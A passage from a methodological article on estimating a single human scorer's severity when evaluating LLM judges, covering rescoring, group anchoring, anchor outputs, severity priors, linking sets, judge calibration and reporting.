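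This remedy assumes that the person's standard is the right one to apply, as it was for the hospital's chief pharmacist. Even then, some of the person's scores will be slips they would correct on a second look. Rater severity can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes. If the pharmacist scores all of system X's answers in March and all of system Y's in May, and becomes stricter in between, Y will look worse than it is. Mixing the two systems' answers in random order prevents this.

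### Scoring the same outputs twice

To measure slips and drift, the evaluator can ask the person to rescore a random sample of the outputs some weeks later, in a new order and without seeing the earlier scores. If the average has fallen, the person has become more severe. If the average is unchanged but individual scores differ, the differences show how often the person slips.

Rescoring can't show whether the person is more severe than other people, because a severe scorer is normally severe both times, so $\alpha_H$ cancels from the comparison. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes the general point that reliability and freedom from bias are distinct, since raters can agree on a biased assessment.

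Rescoring also overstates how closely other people would agree with the person. Suppose that real differences in quality contribute a variance of 0.25, the person's lasting reactions to particular outputs add 0.04, and slips add 0.05. The person's two sets of scores will correlate at 0.29/0.34 = 0.85, because the lasting reactions appear in both. A second person with similar variances but different reactions would correlate with the first at only 0.25/0.34 = 0.74. Rescoring therefore gives an upper limit for $\rho$, the share of variance in the person's scores that reflects real quality. If the person remembers some of the earlier scores, even that limit will be too high.

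LLM judges can be extremely consistent without being accurate. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges needed only one call to reach 0.80 on dependability, which measures how well a judge reproduces its own scores. One judge gave identical scores every time when its randomness setting was zero. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained human scorers were from each other. On one of these sets, which has a five-point range, the best judge typically differed from the human scores by 0.85 points, while the two human scorers typically differed from each other by 0.63.

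### Group anchoring

*Group anchoring* lets an evaluator compare raters who share no outputs. The evaluator divides the outputs between the raters at random, and the program forces the sets to have equal average quality while letting outputs within a set differ. If one rater's set gets lower scores, the model treats that rater as more severe.

In an example from Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, two senior scientists, Avogadro and Brahe, rate the creativity of three junior scientists, while Cavendish and Davey rate four others. The ratings average 4.97 in the first group and 4.53 in the second. The analyst can assume that the two pairs of seniors are equally severe and conclude that the first group of juniors is more creative, or assume that the two groups of juniors are equally creative and conclude that Cavendish and Davey are more severe. Winsteps advises trying both to see how much the results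 depend on the assumption. The analyst can't tell from the ratings which assumption is right, but if the juniors were randomly allocated to the pairs of seniors, that would be a good reason to treat the two groups of juniors as equally creative.

Even random sets of outputs differ in average quality by chance. If output quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit and each set contains 50 outputs, the true averages will typically differ by about 0.2 logits. The program treats the averages as equal, so its standard errors don't account for this difference.

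Without random allocation, the error can be much larger. McManus and colleagues note that in the Royal Colleges' examination, candidates at centres outside the UK often had a lower pass rate, and the UK examiners who travelled there were the most experienced. Group anchoring would have counted some of the candidates' weakness as those examiners' severity. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* describes the same confusion of student differences with examiner differences when an examination runs at several sites.

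For sets that aren't random, the Winsteps documentation suggests "virtual equating", in which content experts match pieces of work of equal quality across the sets. If the only expert is the person who did the scoring, the sets are comparable only by that person's standard.

In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Aramaki (2024) replaced the experts with an automated scorer. They split 1,805 essays and 38 crowd workers into two groups that shared no essays or raters and differed in ability and severity. They trained the scorer on one group's essays and used it to predict the average and spread of ability in the other. Across eight ways of splitting the data, the typical error in severity averaged 0.25 on the study's scale. Linking the groups through ten shared examinees gave the same error, and using five gave 0.37. Analysing each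 group separately, which in effect assumes equal average ability, gave an error of 0.62.

An LLM judge could similarly link two people who scored different outputs by scoring both sets. But all these methods compare raters who have scored something. With only one person, group anchoring can link that person to the judges, though this is seldom necessary because the judges can score the same outputs. Using it to compare the person with other people would require assuming that the judges are, on average, as severe as people, which is often what the evaluator wants to find out.

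### Outputs of known standing

An evaluator may have some outputs whose quality is known from a source other than the single human scorer. These *anchor outputs* help most when many people have already scored them. Sachdeva and Boudol used comments with over 200 annotators each to place LLMs on a human scale, and their procedure would also work for a person. The evaluator mixes the comments in with the outputs the person scores, fixes the comments' quality and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the large group, and estimates the person's severity, which measures $\alpha_H - m$ directly.

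The medical examination roughly indicates how many anchor outputs this takes. The standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 logits after 50 candidates, 0.13 after 100 and 0.09 after 200. The examiners marked on a four-point scale, and a pass-or-fail criterion would need more outputs for the same precision.

The procedure assumes that the person is as severe on the anchor outputs as on the outputs being evaluated, so the two sets should be similar and scored with the same rubric. This assumption can fail badly for LLM judges. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the severities of Sunkavalli's judges changed by −0.84 to 0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. People may be steadier, but an evaluator shouldn't apply a person's severity measured on hate speech to medical advice.

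Few tasks have a public set of outputs with hundreds of scores each. A cheaper anchor is an answer that can be checked against a key, or a good output to which the evaluator has added a defect. Some rubrics make it easy to add a suitable defect. The accuracy rubric for the OpenAI summaries, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reproduce, limits a summary to 5 out of 7 if it contains anything that the article doesn't mention. An evaluator could add one invented detail to each of 100 accurate summaries and count how often a rater gives a 6 or 7, since any such score is too lenient under the rubric, regardless of who the rater is.

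A key lets us measure severity against a rule, not against other people. Suppose a person passes 90% of sound outputs and 15% of outputs with a planted defect, while a judge passes 97% and 40%. In logits, the judge is about 1.3 more lenient than the person on both kinds. If outputs with the defect should fail, the judge's 40% is too high whatever the person's scores are. But the person's 15% could be better or worse than average, because nobody knows how many of these defects other people would miss.

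Planted defects can also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, and then the error rates won't apply to ordinary outputs. Qualities such as tone or helpfulness have no answer key, and these are where people's standards are likely to differ most.

### Putting a prior on the person's severity

When no suitable anchor outputs exist, the evaluator can treat the person as a random draw from the people who might have done the scoring. If their severities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scorers has a 95% chance of being within

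$$\pm\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the group's average. With $\sigma = 0.5$ logits, the range depends on the number of scorers as follows.

| Human scorers | 95% range, in logits |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.98 |
| 2 | ±0.69 |
| 10 | ±0.31 |

Every statement about human standards should include this uncertainty. Judge A was 0.9 logits more lenient than the person, with a standard error of 0.13 after 280 disagreements. The standard error relative to a typical person is $\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.52$, so the 95% range runs from 1.9 logits more lenient to 0.1 more severe. Judge A is probably lenient by human standards, but it could be about average. The person had a 0.60 chance of passing an output of mean quality, but a typical person's chance could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.80.

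More outputs would shrink the 0.13 but not the 0.5. With one scorer, the value of $\sigma$ has to come from outside the data. The table shows the values that several studies of human raters imply.

| Raters | Standard deviation of severity, in logits | 95% range with one scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,259 medical examiners | 0.33 | ±0.65 |
| 15 histotechnology examiners | 0.24 or 0.47, depending on the thresholds | ±0.47 or ±0.92 |
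| 8 supervisors of apprentice teachers | 0.77 | ±1.50 |
| 38 untrained crowd workers | roughly 0.9 to 1.4 | ±1.8 to ±2.7 |

Without estimation error, the medical examiners' figure would be about 0.28. The supervisors' figure comes from the severities listed in *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching*, which range from −1.57 to 0.80. It depends heavily on one very lenient supervisor, without whom it would be 0.46. The crowd workers' figure comes from Uto and Aramaki, after the severities within each of their groups were converted to logits. These workers had no training, so they match some AI evaluations more closely than medical examiners do.

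Logits from separate analyses aren't strictly comparable, so an evaluator can also compare the spread of severity with the spread of quality. In the Royal Colleges' examination, the examiners' standard deviation was 0.38 times the candidates'. In *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, a study of another type of clinical examination, the ratio was 1.35 (0.96 against 0.71 on a 12-point scale). If the outputs in an evaluation have a standard deviation of 1 logit, these ratios suggest a $\sigma$ between about 0.4 and 1.4.

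A value of 0.5 is therefore plausible for trained scorers but too small for untrained ones. It makes sense to repeat the analysis with a smaller and a larger value. Judge A's range would be entirely on the lenient side with $\sigma = 0.33$, but with $\sigma = 0.77$ it would run from 2.4 logits more lenient to 0.6 more severe.

Knowing a scorer's experience, age or sex doesn't narrow the range of likely severity much. McManus and colleagues found that examiners who had seen more candidates were slightly more severe, but the correlation was only 0.08, and age and sex had no significant effect. Severity was roughly normally distributed across examiners, which supports the shape of the prior. The prior would need a different centre if the evaluator had chosen the scorer for being strict.

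Default priors in software can't replace this choice. Uto and Aramaki gave every rater's severity a standard normal prior to estimate the model, not as a finding about people. Giving the person and the LLM judges the same prior also assumes that they come from one population, and the judges will then influence how severe a typical person appears to be.

### What a second person adds

A second person doesn't have to score everything. The evaluator can pick a linking set of perhaps 60 outputs that the first person has already scored, and ask someone else to score them without seeing the existing scores. The difference between the two people's severities is then identified. If $K$ additional people each do this, and each difference from the first person has a standard error of $s$, the remaining variance in $\alpha_H - m$ is

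$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{K}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\right)^{-1}$$

With $s = 0$, this reduces to $\sigma^2/(K+1)$, the variance used to calculate the ranges for several scorers. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, the criterion is pass-or-fail, and the two people disagree on a quarter of the outputs. Sixty outputs give about 15 disagreements and a standard error of 0.52, so the 95% range narrows from ±0.98 to ±0.80. With 240 outputs it narrows to ±0.73, and adding more outputs could never bring it below ±0.69.

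Adding people narrows the range much more than collecting more scores from one person. If one additional person scores 360 outputs, the range is ±0.72. If nine people each score a different 40 of those outputs, the range is about ±0.46 for the same total work.

In this plan, the first person has scored every output and so links all the other scorers. If several people divide the outputs between them and most outputs get only one score, everyone should score the same linking set, as DeMars and colleagues advise. The simulations of sparse designs suggest that this set can be small. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* linked groups of examiners who saw no students in common by asking each examiner to score four videos of student performances. The researchers had previously used two videos, and chose four as a compromise between stronger links and the examiners' time.

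The additional scorers have to come from the group whose standard matters, and they should work independently. Someone the first scorer trained may share that scorer's severity, which would make people look more alike than they are.

### Calibrating a judge to human scores

Many evaluators respond to leniency by *calibrating* the judge. They have a person score a few outputs, calculate the average gap between the person's scores and the judge's, and add that gap to all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays with 200 random splits, each time setting aside 400 essays and calibrating each judge on human-scored essays from the rest. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on the essays set aside, averaged over the judges, on the 0–1,000 scale.

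| Calibration | Human-scored essays used | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Adding the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Adding the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Adding the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Linear equating also stretches or compresses a judge's scores, and equipercentile equating matches the two score distributions point by point. Linear equating did slightly better than adding the average gap, but the difference is too small to be sure of. Equipercentile equating did worse than both, probably because 100 essays are too few to fit such a flexible correction.

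Ten essays achieve most of the possible improvement, and simple arithmetic explains why. If the error after a perfect correction is $L$, then estimating the average gap from $n$ essays adds an error of about $L/\sqrt{n}$, for a total of

$$L\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $L$ at 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 essays, as in the table. Nearly all the remaining error comes from judges and human scorers disagreeing about particular essays. A constant correction can't remove this disagreement, which comes partly from the judges' errors and partly from slips and varying severity among the human scorers.

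The remaining error still affects pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's before calibration. Calibration on 100 essays reduced that share to 10%, but the share that failed on the human scores and passed on Nova Lite's rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help. On one set of English essays, a trained human scorer wrongly failed 4% by a second scorer's standard, while the median uncalibrated judge wrongly failed 66%.

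These results measure success by agreement with the human scores, however severe or lenient those scores are. If the graders had given every essay 100 points less, calibration would have moved the judges down by 100 points too. The error without calibration would have changed, but the error after calibration would be the same, apart from effects at the ends of the scale. So a small error after calibration doesn't show that the human standard was right. An evaluator who calibrates a judge to one person makes that person the standard, perhaps without meaning to.

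Calibrating to one person is safer when comparing two versions of a judge, because the person's severity affects both in the same way and cancels out. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across calibrations.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

Statisticians outside the Rasch tradition have developed other ways to combine a few human labels with many from a judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a system's failure rate $\theta$, the share of its outputs that fail. They describe the judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share of all outputs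 equal to

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

A person and the judge both label a small set of outputs, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The method finds the values of $\theta$, TPR and FPR that make all the labels most likely, while keeping TPR and FPR within bounds. Shen and colleagues usually set these bounds from the small set, using the ranges that have a 75% probability given the person's labels. The bounds prevent implausible estimates when human labels are scarce. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

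The method has advantages over a Rasch analysis because it doesn't assume that a judge takes the same number of logits off every output, and it makes good use of thousands of outputs that no person has seen. But it handles only pass-or-fail labels so far, and the two sets of outputs must come from the same system under the same conditions.

Correcting the judge's failure rate for its errors against one person's labels doesn't solve the problem of the single scorer, because the correction treats those labels as the truth. Suppose a strict person fails 20 of 100 outputs. The judge flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.80 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.10. If the judge flags 24% of a larger set of outputs, the estimated failure rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. Now suppose a typical person would have failed only 12 of the 100, and the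 judge flagged 11 of those 12 and 13 of the other 88. The judge's flags are the same, but its TPR is now 0.92 and its FPR 0.15, so the estimated failure rate is 12%.

The bounds can't correct this, because they come from the same person's labels. Under the strict person's labels, the bounds on the TPR would be about 0.67 and 0.87, which exclude the 0.92 that a typical person's labels would give. The person's severity, which was an explicit parameter, $\alpha_H$, is now part of the definition of a failure.

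Bounds on the judge's TPR and FPR from an outside study with many human scorers could add new information. But they would describe the judge's errors by the group's standard, while the labels in the small set followed one person's, so the estimate would fall somewhere between the two. Shen and colleagues show that wrong bounds cause a bias that doesn't disappear as the data grow. When failures are rare, an error in the FPR matters more than an equal error in the TPR, and at a failure rate of 10% it matters nine times as much.

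### Reporting an evaluation with one scorer

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, frameworks for automated scoring treat an automated scorer as one more rater whose agreement, severity and fairness need evidence. An evaluator who uses one human scorer should report who that person is, whose standard the person represents, and how the evaluator chose the outputs for the person to score. The evaluator should also report how many outputs the person and each judge both scored, and how consistent the person was on rescoring.

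The report should list separately the results that don't depend on the human scorer's severity, such as the order of the judges and comparisons between systems, so that a reader who doubts the scorer's standard can still use them. It should also give the model version, prompt and date next to every severity estimate.

Any claim about human standards in general should state the prior for scorer severity, its source and at least one alternative value. Pass rates should come with a range for the same reason. For judge A, the report might read: "Judge A was 0.9 logits more lenient than our one human scorer (standard error 0.13). We did not measure how typical this scorer is. If the severity of qualified scorers has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, an assumption based on published examinations, judge A is between 1.9 logits more lenient and 0.1 logits more severe than a typical scorer."
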